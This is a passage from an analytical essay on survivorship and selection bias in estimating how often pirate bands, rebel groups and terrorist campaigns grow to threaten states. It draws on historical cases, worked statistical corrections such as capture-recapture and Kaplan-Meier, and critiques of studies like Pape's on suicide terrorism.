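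Many of the crews were also related. Rediker traces more than 70% of the pirates to two connected families of crews that split, merged and trained one another's captains. The 63 crews therefore provide less evidence than 63 unrelated groups would, and the uncertainty is greater than the 5% figure implies.

Somali piracy grew quickly after 2005 and collapsed almost as fast. In *Pirate Trails* (2013), the World Bank and its partners counted 179 hijacked ships between April 2005 and December 2012 and estimated the ransoms at $339 million to $413 million. The International Maritime Bureau attributed 237 attacks to Somali pirates in 2011 and only 15 in 2013, after navies increased their patrols and shipping companies put armed guards on board. A few hijackings since late 2023 have shown that Somali piracy can revive.

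Most estimates put the number of Somali pirates at about 1,000 to 3,000. At the peak of the prosecutions, around 20 countries were holding or had convicted a total of more than 1,000 suspects. Somali crews are harder to count than Atlantic ones because investors often hired men for a single voyage. A crew might exist for only a few weeks, while its investor stayed in business for years. Mohamed Abdi Hassan, one of the best-known organisers, had been in piracy for eight years when he announced his retirement in 2013. Belgian police arrested him that October.

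The Somali pirates kept captured ships off coastal towns for months without having to defeat the national government, which had little presence on that coast. Almost anywhere else, holding ships for that long would look like control of territory. UN investigators reported that Somali officials had given Hassan a diplomatic passport, which suggests some influence over the government but falls well short of capturing it.

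### The South China pirate confederation

In the early 1800s, pirates on the coast of southern China grew powerful enough that an empire had to bargain with them. Dian Murray describes their rise in *Pirates of the South China Coast, 1790–1810* (1987). In the 1790s the Tây Sơn rulers of Vietnam, who were fighting a civil war, hired Chinese pirates as a navy and gave them ships, ranks and safe harbours. After the Tây Sơn lost the war in 1802, the pirates returned to the Chinese province of Guangdong without a patron and began fighting one another.

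In 1805 seven Chinese pirate leaders signed an agreement that set rules for attacks and for dividing the proceeds. One soon left, and the others organised their followers into six fleets under Zheng Yi's command. After he died in 1807, his widow, Zheng Yi Sao, took over. At its height the confederation had between 50,000 and 70,000 people, at least ten times Rediker's estimate of the number of pirates in the whole Atlantic over eleven years. It sold protection to fishing boats and merchants along the coast, and by the end of 1808 it had destroyed nearly half of Guangdong's war fleet.

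The Chinese government tried to starve the pirates by keeping trading ships in port. It also hired Portuguese vessels to fight them. Neither measure worked well enough, so the government offered an amnesty. In April 1810 Zheng Yi Sao went unarmed to the governor-general's headquarters in Canton to negotiate. More than 17,000 pirates surrendered. Most went free with their loot, and Zhang Bao, her second-in-command, became a naval officer. The government executed or banished a few hundred others.

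This clearly meets the test of forcing a major concession, but the bargain also ended the confederation, five years after it had formed. The confederation was already divided when the government negotiated with it, as one of the six fleet commanders had quarrelled with Zhang Bao and surrendered months earlier.

A rate based on this case depends almost entirely on the unit. The case can be counted as one successful confederation, six successful fleets or many hundreds of successful crews. Counting from the small gangs of the 1780s gives one success among a large and unknown number of attempts. The coast was also unusual, since an earlier pirate leader there, Zheng Zhilong, had become a Chinese naval commander in 1628, and his son later seized Taiwan from the Dutch. A new pirate gang in Guangdong in 1790 therefore deserved better odds of growing to threaten a state than a crew leaving Nassau.

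The one-in-three success rate across the Atlantic, Somali and South China waves of piracy is worthless as a base rate. Historians of piracy return to the South China confederation because it grew so large, so the sample is biased toward success.

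## Correcting a rate for missing groups, unfinished cases and many attempts

A researcher who can estimate how many failed groups are missing from a list of armed groups can correct the list's escalation rate with simple arithmetic. The correction lowers the estimated danger from each new group, but it does not change the number of wars that armed groups have fought.

### Adding back the missing failures

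Let E be the number of recorded groups that escalated, F the number of recorded failures, and d the fraction of all failures that made it onto the list. The real number of failures is then F/d, and the true escalation rate is:

E ÷ (E + F/d)

Of the 1,274 pairings of a group and a state that Rubin and Malone studied, 260 reached 25 battle deaths in a year and 1,014 did not. If the dataset contains only half of the pairings that fell short, the true number is 2,028, and the share that reached the threshold falls from 20.4% to 11.4%. In the same dataset, 78 pairings reached the higher threshold of 1,000 battle deaths in a year and 1,196 did not.

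| Fraction of failures recorded (d) | Reached 25 battle deaths in a year | Reached 1,000 battle deaths in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.4% | 6.1% |
| 0.5 | 11.4% | 3.2% |
| 0.25 | 6.0% | 1.6% |

Nobody has measured d for Malone's dataset, so the values in the table are assumptions. Uganda gives some idea of how low d can be. Lewis found twelve groups there that never became viable, and UCDP/PRIO probably lists only three of them, which would make d 0.25 for that dataset. Malone's dataset has no minimum number of deaths and should miss fewer failures, so its d may be closer to 0.5 than to 0.25.

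The last column is slightly too low when d is below 1, because it scales up all 1,196 failures. These include 182 pairings that passed 25 deaths without reaching 1,000, and researchers are much less likely to miss a conflict of that size than a group that hardly fought. Scaling up only the 1,014 smaller cases raises the rates from 3.2% to 3.4% and from 1.6% to 1.8%.

The formula also assumes that the list includes every escalation, which is reasonable for major wars but less so near the 25-death threshold. *The underreported death toll of wars* cites a comparison of UCDP's records for Afghanistan with the US military's, in which only 53% of events appeared in both. A group that fought dozens of times would still appear in the data, but its recorded deaths might stay below 25, and researchers would then count it as a failure. If 26 of the 1,014 failures were actually such escalations, the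 corrected rate with d at 0.5 would be 12.6% instead of 11.4%.

### Estimating hidden groups from overlapping lists

Capture-recapture is a way to estimate d instead of guessing it. Jewell, Spagat and Jewell, in *Capture-Recapture Estimation of War Deaths*, explain the method with fish. A biologist catches some fish from a pond, tags them and puts them back, then catches a second batch and counts the tags. If many fish in the second catch have tags, the first catch probably included most of the fish in the pond. The estimated total is the size of the first catch times the size of the second, divided by the number of fish caught twice.

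Lists of armed groups can take the place of the catches. Suppose newspapers name 60 failed groups, police files name 40, and 20 groups appear in both. The newspapers have half of the groups that the police knew about, so they probably have about half of all failed groups:

60 × 40 ÷ 20 = 120

The two lists together contain 80 different groups. That leaves an estimated 40 that are on neither list, so d for the combined list is 80/120, or 0.67.

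The calculation works only if every failed group had some chance of appearing on a list. A conspiracy that broke up before any outsider heard of it had no such chance, and Jewell and colleagues point out that no statistical technique can recover such cases. The researcher also has to recognise when the same group appears on two lists, which is hard when groups change names. Missing five of the 20 matches would raise the estimate from 120 to 160.

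Some groups are also much easier to notice than others. Jewell and colleagues give an example in which half of all deaths always appear on both lists, while the other half have a 50% chance of appearing on each. With 1,000 deaths, each list would have about 750, and about 625 would be on both. The formula would give a total of 900. Together the lists contain 875 different deaths, so the formula would account for only 25 of the 125 missing deaths.

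Finally, the simple formula assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that being on one does not change a group's chance of being on the other. This assumption is unlikely to hold, because journalists often learn about armed groups from the police. If being on one list tripled a group's odds of being on the other in the newspaper example, there would be 120 hidden groups instead of 40, and d would be 0.40 instead of 0.67.

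Both answers fit the two lists perfectly. Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021) explain in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* that every capture-recapture estimate depends on an assumption about the unseen cases that the data cannot test. A third list allows a weaker assumption than independence, but that assumption is also untestable. They advise researchers who cannot justify an assumption to publish no estimate. Jewell and colleagues suggest giving upper or lower bounds instead. When one list draws on another, as with police and newspapers, the simple formula usually underestimates the total, so its result can serve as a rough minimum.

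Uganda seems like a natural place to try this because there are at least three lists of its rebel groups. But Lewis built her list partly from the Amnesty Commission's records and newspaper articles, so it is far from independent of the other two. Researchers would need to start from the raw sources and match the groups by name.

Cullen Hendrix and Idean Salehyan have proposed using capture-recapture to estimate the true number of conflict events, according to the Strauss Center's *No News Is Good News*. A study of ransomware shows how well the method might work for small armed groups. In *Estimating The Number Of Ransomware Attacks*, Meurs, Junger and colleagues (2025) used it to estimate how often criminals locked a Dutch company's data and demanded payment. They combined police reports, the records of a company that helps victims recover, and websites where attackers publish stolen data.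 Their estimates for large and medium companies looked reliable, but they judged their estimate of 2,373 attacks on small companies to be too high. Only 12 of the 332 recorded attacks on small companies appeared on more than one list, compared with 19 of 57 for large companies. Estimates for small armed groups are likely to have the same problem, since many groups may appear in only one police file or newspaper story.

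More elaborate models can allow for links between the sources. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (Zens and Sigman, 2026) used one to study shipwrecks and other deadly incidents from 2014 to 2025. It estimated that the records include 60–71% of the incidents but 66–85% of the deaths, because small incidents were the most likely to go unreported. If armed groups follow the same pattern, failed groups are missing from records more often than groups that escalated, as the correction formula assumes.

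### Groups that are still active

Statisticians call a group right-censored if it was still active when the data ended. Gaibulloev and Sandler studied 586 terrorist groups, of which 215 were right-censored.

Much of the difference between estimates of how many groups last ten years comes from how they count groups that were still active when the data ended. Gaibulloev and Sandler report that about 68% of their groups existed for ten years or less. That is about 398 groups, more than the 371 that had ended, so it must include some young groups that were still active. Counting those groups as ended gives a ten-year survival rate of about 32%. The 48% calculated earlier from Phillips's figures probably comes from counting such groups as survivors. The true rate for groups on this list should be between the two.

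The standard way to handle unfinished cases is the Kaplan–Meier method, which counts each group only for as long as researchers could observe it. If they follow ten groups from the day each formed, and six end while four are still active when the data stop, the method counts those four only up to that date.

| Year of the group's life | Groups observed | Ended during the year | Data stop at the end of the year | Survived this year | Survived from the start |
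|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 | 1 | 6/10 = 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 4/5 = 80% | 48% |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 = 67% | 32% |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2/2 = 100% | 32% |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/1 = 100% | 32% |

Each figure in the last column is the figure above it multiplied by the share of groups that survived that row's year. For example, the figure after two years is 60% × 80% = 48%. A group that can no longer be tracked after its first year is counted only in the first row.

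The estimated three-year survival rate is 32%. Observation of two groups ended before their third year. Counting them as failures would give 20%, counting them as survivors would give 40%, and leaving them out would give 25%. The method assumes that those two groups had the same chance of surviving as others of their age. That would be wrong if, for example, the police had recently become much better at breaking up new groups. The last two rows depend on only one or two groups, so they are weak evidence about long-term survival.

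The same table can also correct for some left truncation. Suppose researchers discover four more groups only because each was still active at the start of its third year, and one then ends during that year. These groups belong in the table only from year three, because the researchers would never have heard of any that collapsed earlier. Adding them in year three gives a three-year survival rate of 34%. Adding them from year one would raise it to 45%, because the table would include four groups that could not have failed in their first two years.

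This adjustment works only if researchers observed at least some groups from the beginning. If every group in a dataset had already lasted a year before anyone recorded it, the data contain no information about first-year survival.

Estimating escalation requires more care than estimating survival, because a group that disbands can no longer escalate. Suppose 100 groups form. In the first year, five escalate to war and 45 disband. In the second year, another five escalate and the remaining 45 disband. The escalation rate is 10%. Censoring the disbanded groups in a Kaplan–Meier table would instead give 1 − (0.95 × 0.90) = 14.5%, because it treats them as if they could still go to war.

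Survival studies can also mislead readers who count every ending as a failure. In Gaibulloev and Sandler's data, 25 groups ended in victory and 106 through a political process. When they left out these 131 groups, having bases in more countries no longer had a statistically significant link with survival, but being larger still did.

### Samples with no escalations

If none of the groups in a sample escalated, the observed rate is zero, but the true rate may be higher. With a true rate of 1%, a sample of 20 groups would usually contain no escalations. It is therefore more useful to estimate how high the true rate could be before finding no escalations would be surprising.

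If each group independently has a probability p of escalating, the chance that none of n groups escalates is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound, which is very close to the earlier shortcut of 3/n when n is reasonably large.

| Groups with no escalation | 3/n | Exact upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 25.9% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.0% |

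If all n recorded attempts failed, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 3/n, so it takes about 300 failures in a row to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. If researchers overlooked a single success, the bound would rise to about 4.7/n.

The number of independent cases may be much smaller than the number of groups. The bound of about 5% for Atlantic pirates assumed 63 separate crews, but more than 70% of the pirates belonged to two families of connected crews. If each family counted as one case and the other 19 or so crews were unrelated, there would be about 21 independent cases and the bound would be about 13%.

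### The danger from many groups

A government that faces one new group with a 1% chance of escalating can reasonably expect it to fail. If it faces many such groups, it also needs to know the chance that at least one escalates. For n independent groups, that is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 69 groups at 1% each, the chance is 50%. The table shows how quickly it grows.

| Chance for each group | 10 groups | 69 groups | 300 groups |
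|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 6.7% | 25.9% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 50.0% | 95.1% |
| 6.1% | 46.7% | 98.7% | over 99.9% |

Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, applied the same reasoning to attacks. They wanted to know whether the attack on New York on 11 September 2001, which killed 2,749 people by the count they used, was a statistical outlier. They removed it from a database of 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007 and used the rest to estimate the chance of another as large. One model gave a chance of about 0.0027% per attack, or one in 37,000, which means about a 30% chance of at least one such attack in 13,274. Their other models gave between 11% and 35%, so an attack on that scale was not especially surprising.

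"Estimating the Historical and Future Probabilities of Large Terrorist Events" forecast the chance of at least one more attack as large as 9/11 between 2012 and 2021. The chance depended heavily on the number of deadly attacks. It was 4–12% with 400 a year, 19–46% with 2,000, and 64–94% with 10,000. Each range comes from using different statistical models, because there are too few very large attacks to show which model is right.

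These calculations treat each attack or group as independent of the others. Clauset and Woodard think this assumption works reasonably well for the whole world over several decades, but would be foolish to rely on in detail. In their data, deadly attacks rose from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, mostly because of the conflicts in Iraq and Afghanistan.

Shared causes like these can make escalations come in clusters. Suppose 69 groups operate in a region where the government has a 10% chance of collapsing. If it collapses, each group has a 10% chance of escalating, and otherwise none can. Each group's overall chance is still 1%, but the chance of at least one escalation is only about 10%, instead of the 50% it would be if the groups' chances were independent. If the collapse does happen, though, about seven groups will probably escalate at once, which could be much harder for the region's governments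 to handle.

Splintering also makes groups less independent of one another. If the 69 groups were 23 families of three, and either all or none of the groups in each family escalated, the chance of at least one escalation would be 21%. Splinters may also start with advantages that new groups lack. Rubin and Malone give the example of al-Shabaab in Somalia, which kept the Eritrean government's support when it split from the Islamic Courts Union. Their margins of error also allow for links between groups that fought the same state.

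Learning by armed groups or governments changes the chance of escalation over time. Suppose the first 23 groups each have a 0.5% chance of escalating, the next 23 have 1%, and the last 23 have 2% because they copied what worked. The chance of at least one escalation is 56%. It would also be 56% if each group's chance had instead fallen from 2% to 0.5% because the government learned. But the next group's chance would be at least 2% if the groups were learning and at most 0.5% if the government was, even though the historical average would be about 1.2% in both cases.

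A success can also encourage more people to try, as Museveni's did in Uganda. Such successes might increase the number of wars even if they don't improve each group's chances.

Major wars are common worldwide, despite the low rate for each group, because there have been so many armed groups. The 78 pairings that reached 1,000 battle deaths in a year did so over 43 years, which is nearly two a year. If only a quarter of the failures are on record, correcting for the missing ones raises the number of pairings from 1,274 to 4,862 and lowers the rate from 6.1% to 1.6%, but there are still 78 major wars. The correction therefore lowers the risk an official would estimate for one new group, but not the number of wars to expect worldwide.

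### Why a few conflicts cause most of the deaths

In an escalation rate, a war that kills 1,000 people counts the same as one that kills a million. The expected loss from a new group also depends on how much harm it does if it grows. Suppose that of 1,000 new groups, 980 cause ten deaths each, 19 cause 5,000 each, and one causes 500,000. Only 2% of the groups become dangerous, but the average is about 605 deaths per group, and the largest group causes 83% of the total. A researcher who studied a random 200 of these groups would have an 80% chance of missing that one, and would then probably estimate the average at about 105.

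Real wars are similarly uneven. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) examined civil wars between 1946 and 2008, using data with a minimum of 25 battle deaths a year. The median war caused 684 battle deaths, while China's civil war caused more than a million from 1946 onward. If all 264 finished wars had been the size of the median, they would have caused about 180,000 battle deaths in total.

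A war can become large by starting with heavy fighting, lasting a long time, or intensifying. Clauset and colleagues found that length explained little. Ethiopia's conflict with the Oromo Liberation Front had caused an estimated 650 deaths after 25 years, whereas the much larger war in China lasted only four years after 1946. They then simulated wars with a constant yearly death toll, which produced too few wars with 1,000 to 100,000 deaths. When they let the yearly toll rise and fall as it had in real wars, the simulated sizes closely matched the historical ones.

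In their data, each additional year of war carried about a 10% risk that the yearly death toll would roughly double and a 1% risk that it would grow at least tenfold. Large decreases were about as likely as large increases, but the increases add more deaths than the decreases remove. If a war with 100 deaths this year is equally likely to grow tenfold or shrink to a tenth, next year's toll will average 505, halfway between 1,000 and 10. A few wars that grow several times in a row can therefore cause most of the deaths.

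Statisticians call such data heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme cases are rare but make up a large part of the total. In one common model, the power law, the share of cases at or above size x is proportional to x raised to the power −(α − 1), so a smaller α means a heavier tail. Clauset and his co-authors estimated α separately for terrorist attacks and for wars between states.

| | α | Cases ten times as large are | Total deaths among them, compared with the smaller cases |
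|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorist attacks with at least 10 deaths | 2.4 | 25 times rarer | 0.4 times as many |
| Wars between states with at least 7,061 battle deaths | 1.53 | 3.4 times rarer | 3 times as many |

Larger wars between states are rarer, but their size more than makes up for their rarity, so the very largest wars cause most of the deaths. Large terrorist attacks are much rarer than small ones but still add substantially to the total number of deaths. *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* reports a regular relationship between the size and frequency of attacks, like the one Lewis Fry Richardson found for wars. Existing models of how often terrorism happens could not reproduce this relationship.

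Civil wars are the more relevant comparison for armed groups, and their tail is less extreme. Clauset and colleagues found that civil wars with more than about 500 deaths in a year tended to become less deadly the next year, while large wars between states showed no such tendency. They suggest that rebels may run short of recruits and money sooner than governments do. This limit might be weaker for rebels who have foreign support or who build something like a state of their own.

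Even with that limit, predictions for a particular war are very uncertain. When Clauset and colleagues simulated hypothetical civil wars in the United States, China, India and Nigeria, most results for each country fell between 1,000 and one million battle deaths.

Averages from past wars are also unreliable, because they depend heavily on whether the data include a few enormous wars. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) examines 565 conflicts over two thousand years, each with more than 3,000 casualties. The distribution of casualties has such a heavy tail that the average appears infinite at first glance. The true average must be finite, since a war cannot kill more people than are alive, but it could be much higher than the average of the wars on record.

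Counts of battle deaths also leave out some of the worst violence by armed groups. Uppsala University reports that deaths from deliberate attacks on civilians rose more than fivefold in 2025, to about 76,500, mainly because of massacres after a paramilitary alliance captured the Sudanese city of El Fasher.

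## Testing explanations of growth against the groups that failed

A corrected escalation rate gives the odds that a new group will grow into a threat to the state, but it does not explain why some groups grow and others collapse. The histories of successful groups offer many possible reasons, such as a foreign backer, loyal villagers or a hated occupier. To test any of them, researchers have to find out how often failed groups had the same advantages.

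### Famous theories on a wider set of cases

Barbara Geddes retested three well-known arguments in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (1990), using cases she had not chosen for their outcome. The simplest argument was that labour repression helped countries grow. Scholars of rapid growth in developing countries usually studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, and many of them reached this conclusion because all five governments kept tight control over workers.

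Geddes scored developing countries from one to four on labour repression and compared the scores with economic growth from 1960 to 1982. In East Asia, repression accounted for 56% of the variation in growth. Across the developing world it accounted for 7%, and countries that repressed labour more grew, if anything, slightly more slowly.

The East Asian figure was misleading because economies there grew an average of 5.2% a year, compared with 1.0% in Africa. A scholar who studied only that region was mostly studying successes, perhaps without noticing. Someone who studied only Afghan and Syrian rebels, who have both taken a capital since 2021, would make the same mistake.

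Studying only successes can also hide a real cause. A statistician with data on just the five fast-growing countries would have found no link between repression and growth, and might have decided that repression had no effect. Geddes points out that five cases contain too little information to show whether it did. Even a random sample can mislead if the failures have disappeared from the records.

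Geddes also retested the sociologist Theda Skocpol's theory of revolution. In *States and Social Revolutions* (1979), Skocpol drew mainly on France, Russia and China to argue that foreign military pressure pushes a government into reforms, which a powerful landowning class then resists. The elite splits, and peasants in self-governing villages take the chance to revolt. Skocpol also examined some countries without revolutions, such as Japan and Prussia, which faced threats at least as severe as France's but whose upper classes were too dependent on the state to block reform. However, she did not use such countries to test her claim that foreign pressure starts this sequence.

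Geddes tested that claim on nine Latin American countries that had the kind of villages and landowners the theory requires. She counted a country as threatened if it lost a war and also was invaded or lost territory, and she allowed 20 years for a revolution to follow.

| | Revolution | No revolution |
|---|---|---|
| Defeat in the previous 20 years | 1 (Bolivia, 1952) | 7 |
| No such defeat | 2 (Mexico, 1910; Nicaragua, 1979) | All other periods |

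Only one of the eight defeats led to a revolution. Geddes concluded that a broader set of cases would have led Skocpol to different findings, but did not consider her own test decisive.

Sekhon showed in *Quality Meets Quantity* (2004) that the same table can support Skocpol if her theory is about probabilities. He filled in the last cell with a conservative count of the 20-year periods that had neither a defeat nor a revolution, about 34. Revolutions therefore followed one in eight defeats but occurred in only about one in 18 of the other periods.

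With only three revolutions, that difference could easily be luck. If the three had fallen at random among the 44 periods, at least one would have landed among the eight defeats 46% of the time. Sekhon adds that weak states may attract more foreign attacks and also have more revolutions, in which case defeat need not be the cause. Still, the apparent effect is clearly smaller when all the periods are counted. All three of Skocpol's main cases combined foreign pressure with revolution, but only one of the eight defeats did, and that rate is more useful to a government that has just lost a war.

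Geddes's last example shows that a study's end date can also bias its conclusions. The economist Albert Hirschman argued that competing groups in Chile would eventually learn to control inflation. His data ended in 1961, when inflation had fallen to 10% from 33% two years earlier, but it soon rose again. A history of an armed group has the same problem if it stops at the group's peak. An account of the South China pirates that ended in 1808 would describe a fleet that the empire could not defeat and omit the pirates' surrender two years later.

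### Foreign sponsors

Foreign support is among the most popular explanations for civil war, but most research on it covers only groups already fighting one. Rubin and Malone used the Armed Groups Dataset to include groups that never fought in a civil war. They counted a group as sponsored if a foreign state had ever deliberately given it weapons, money, training, sanctuary or political support.

| | Reached 25 battle deaths in a year | Did not | Share that escalated |
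|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsored | 169 | 159 | 52% |
| Not sponsored | 91 | 855 | 10% |

Including the groups that failed makes sponsorship look more important here. Of the groups that escalated, 65% had a sponsor, compared with 16% of those that did not escalate. Learning that a group has a sponsor therefore raises its estimated chance of escalating from 20% to 52%.

Sponsors may not cause the difference, because they have good reason to choose groups that would have grown anyway. France offered to help the American revolutionaries after they won the Battle of Saratoga. When the Carter administration was deciding which Afghan rebels to support, its analysts favoured those with a record of military success. Rubin and Malone found that groups were more likely to have a sponsor if they had a political wing, combat veterans among their first members, or ethnic kin in a neighbouring state or major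 power.

To separate sponsorship from these advantages, they built a statistical model that predicted escalation from the traits that attract sponsors, such as veterans and poor neighbouring countries. They then added sponsorship to the model and checked how much its predictions improved for groups that had not been used to fit it. They measured this by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen group that escalated than to a randomly chosen group that did not. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

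| Information in the model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Sponsorship only | 0.72 |
| Traits that attract sponsors | 0.897 |
| Both | 0.921 |

Adding sponsorship improved the score by only 0.024. Rubin and Malone conclude that a group's own strengths probably explain both why it finds a sponsor and why it goes to war. They also suggest that sponsors may have little effect on the balance of a conflict because their help prompts other states to help the government. In Angola, American and South African support for the UNITA rebels brought in Soviet and Cuban support for the other side.

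Another of their results is harder to reconcile with that conclusion. Adding sponsorship cut the model's deviance, a measure of how badly it fits the data, from 782 to 692. If sponsorship had no further link with escalation, the deviance would fall by more than 4 only about one time in 20. Rubin and Malone say the larger model was not significantly better, but a drop of 91 is normally overwhelming evidence that it was. If about 20% of the groups used to fit the model escalated, as in the full dataset, sponsorship alone would reduce the deviance by about 198, so nearly half of its explanatory power would remain after accounting for the other traits.

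A factor may also have a large causal effect even if it improves prediction only slightly. If sponsors helped nearly every group that had veterans and a political wing, and that help was decisive, adding sponsorship to a model that already included those traits would improve its predictions very little. Sponsorship may even produce some of the traits, since a foreign government could help a group set up its political wing.

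The greatest weakness is that the dataset records whether a group ever had a sponsor, but not whether the sponsor arrived before the war. Rubin and Malone cite separate data by Belgin San-Akca, in which 81 of 126 sponsored groups that fought civil wars (64%) received support before reaching 25 battle deaths. If that share also applies to the 169 sponsored groups that escalated, about 60 of them had no sponsor when they escalated. Counting those 60 as unsponsored changes the escalation rates to 41% with a sponsor and 15% without. Sponsored groups would then have been nearly three times as likely to escalate, instead of more than five times.

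Even that gap may overstate the effect of sponsorship, because a group that survives for 20 years has more time both to find a sponsor and to reach 25 deaths. Rubin and Malone argue that cutting off foreign support is unlikely to prevent civil wars, though it may delay them or make them less deadly. Undated records are not enough to support that claim. It seems more likely that sponsors mostly choose promising groups and then make them somewhat more dangerous.

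### Informers and kinship in Uganda

Uganda's rebels fit the view that sponsors wait for signs of strength. Larson and Lewis report that foreign governments gave each of the 16 groups a few light weapons at most until it had lasted at least two years and shown that it could fight. The Lord's Resistance Army received no substantial help from Sudan until 1994, more than five years after it formed. Something other than foreign aid must therefore explain why four of the groups became viable and twelve failed.

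Lewis argues that new rebel groups survived or failed depending on whether local people informed on them. A new group is too small to survive a serious army raid, and nearby villagers often know roughly where it is, so a few informers can destroy it. Before anyone knows how strong the rebels will become, the villagers have to decide whether to keep quiet. They rely on rumours, and they believe the ones that come from relatives.

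According to Lewis, rebels try to influence these rumours by winning small, easy fights against government forces and by treating villagers well. The Khmer Rouge in Cambodia and Renamo in Mozambique, like the LRA, were less violent towards local civilians when they started than they were later. A researcher who studied these groups only at their height could easily conclude that new rebels use terror to keep villagers quiet.

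Larson and Lewis turned the argument into a mathematical model of a village network. Each villager can inform the government or stay silent, and neighbours who find out can punish an informer. Secrecy is easiest to maintain when news can reach everyone through only a few links. If the network is split into separate clusters, favourable news about the rebels never reaches some of them. People in those clusters inform, and nobody punishes them because their neighbours haven't heard the news either.

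The model implies that rebels should survive more often in ethnically uniform areas, where marriage connects more families, even if the people there have no special grievance against the government. In much of rural Africa, people have to marry outside their clan but usually marry within their ethnic group, which over generations connects families across dozens of miles. Ethnically mixed areas often lie along old migration routes, where small communities settled next to one another and seldom intermarried.

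The Ugandan groups fit the prediction. Larson and Lewis used a standard measure of ethnic diversity, the chance that two randomly chosen residents belong to different ethnic groups. It averaged 0.20 where the viable armed groups started and 0.47 where the others did. They report a p-value of 0.03, but they tested for a difference in only one direction. Testing for a difference in either direction would give about 0.06, which is suggestive but not strong evidence, and only four of the armed groups were viable.

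They also tested whether terrain, poverty, closeness to a border, exclusion from government or ethnic uniformity predicted where groups formed, and none did. Ethnic diversity may therefore affect whether rebels survive without affecting where they start. But with only 16 launches, the analysis could have missed all but the strongest patterns.

Larson and Lewis compared two groups that started in eastern Uganda in 1987, the Uganda People's Army (UPA) and Fight Obote Back Again (FOBA). They chose areas with similar terrain, wealth and access to borders. The UPA started in an ethnically uniform area and fought until 1992 from at least two bases, while FOBA started in an ethnically mixed area and never became viable.

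The main competing explanation is that the UPA's supporters had more to complain about than FOBA's. The Iteso, the ethnic group behind the UPA, made up about 6% of Uganda's population and held 3.2% of cabinet seats. The Samia and Japadhola, who provided much of FOBA's early leadership, made up 1.1% and 1.5% of the population and each held 3.2% of the seats. Larson and Lewis do not think either area was particularly underrepresented. The figures give some support to the grievance explanation, but 3.2% is about one seat in a cabinet of 31, so one more Iteso minister would have closed the gap.

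Nobody recorded who gossiped with whom in these villages in 1987, so the statistical test uses ethnic uniformity as a proxy for the networks. The result is hard to interpret because people who share an ethnicity might also protect rebels out of loyalty. Lewis's interviews are better evidence about why villagers kept quiet, but they come from the same 16 groups that the theory is meant to explain. She applies the argument mainly to rural areas of weak states. It may not hold where families marry differently or where the government has informers in every village.

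### Suicide attacks and foreign occupation

*The Strategic Logic of Suicide Terrorism* (Pape, 2003) examines why some groups use suicide attacks. Pape collected every such attack he could find from 1980 to 2001. By his count, 178 of the 188 attacks (95%) aimed to force a democracy to withdraw from land that the attackers considered their own. He concluded that occupying more countries could lead to more terrorism. According to Duck of Minerva's *Time to Put Dying to Win Out to Pasture* (2013), the foreign policy scholar Stephen Walt was still citing Pape's work a decade later while calling for fewer American troops in Muslim countries.

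In *Design, Inference, and the Strategic Logic of Suicide Terrorism* (2008), Ashworth, Clinton and colleagues objected that Pape had studied only suicide attacks, the outcome he wanted to explain. His 95% is the share of suicide attacks that were about occupation. To know whether occupation makes suicide tactics more likely, he needed to compare the share of attacks over occupation that used them with the share of all other attacks that did.

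Pape reported 4,155 terrorist attacks in the period but had no data on the motives behind 3,967 of them. The next table shows how much the answer depends on those 3,967 attacks.

| Non-suicide attacks that were about occupation | Suicide share of attacks about occupation | Suicide share of other attacks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 178 of 178 (100%) | 10 of 3,977 (0.3%) | +99.7 points |
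| 3,756 of 3,967 (95%) | 178 of 3,934 (4.5%) | 10 of 221 (4.5%) | 0 |
| All 3,967 | 178 of 4,145 (4.3%) | 10 of 10 (100%) | −95.7 points |

Pape's data fit all three rows. Ashworth and colleagues give the possible range as −0.957 to 0.944, though the counts allow a maximum of 0.997. The extremes are absurd, but the middle row could be true. If most terrorist groups of any kind were fighting over territory, occupation could be extremely common among suicide attackers without making suicide attacks any more likely.

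Pape replied in *Methods and Findings in the Study of Suicide Terrorism* (2008) that the criticism was "simply wrong". He argued that he had collected all the suicide attacks and that a complete set cannot suffer from sample bias. According to the excerpts in *How (not) to study suicide terrorism* (2021), he conceded that leaving out campaigns that never happened limited what the article could claim. He also pointed to his later book, *Dying to Win* (2005). In passages quoted in Good Authority's *Reassessing the Reassessment of the Logic of Suicide Terrorism*, he says the book compares cases with and without suicide terrorism.

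The first defence fails because a complete list of suicide attacks still omits attacks that used other methods, just as a complete list of successful rebellions omits the failed ones.

Pape's book is a better answer, but its comparison has gaps. Ashworth and colleagues point out in a rejoinder that Pape used a broad definition of occupation to explain al-Qaeda's attacks, which he attributed to the group's belief that the United States controlled the governments of Arabia. Yet his list of occupations left out Germany, Japan and South Korea, where American troops had been stationed throughout the period. It also included Iraq but not Afghanistan. Adding peaceful cases would lower the rate at which occupations lead to suicide attacks.

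Later work has given Pape's case little support. The rejoinder reports that Sara Jackson Wade and Dan Reiter found only weak support for his claim that democracies are more likely to be targets. *How (not) to study suicide terrorism* reports that Michael Horowitz found in 2010 that Pape's findings did not hold in a larger set of cases. Pape still argued that occupation was the main cause after publishing another book, *Cutting the Fuse*. He may be right about many individual campaigns, but his original data cannot show how much an occupation changes the risk.

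Ashworth and colleagues note that data on all 4,155 attacks could help explain why terrorists choose suicide attacks, but not why people turn to terrorism at all. Explaining that would require data on groups with similar grievances that never used terrorism.

### When successes are enough

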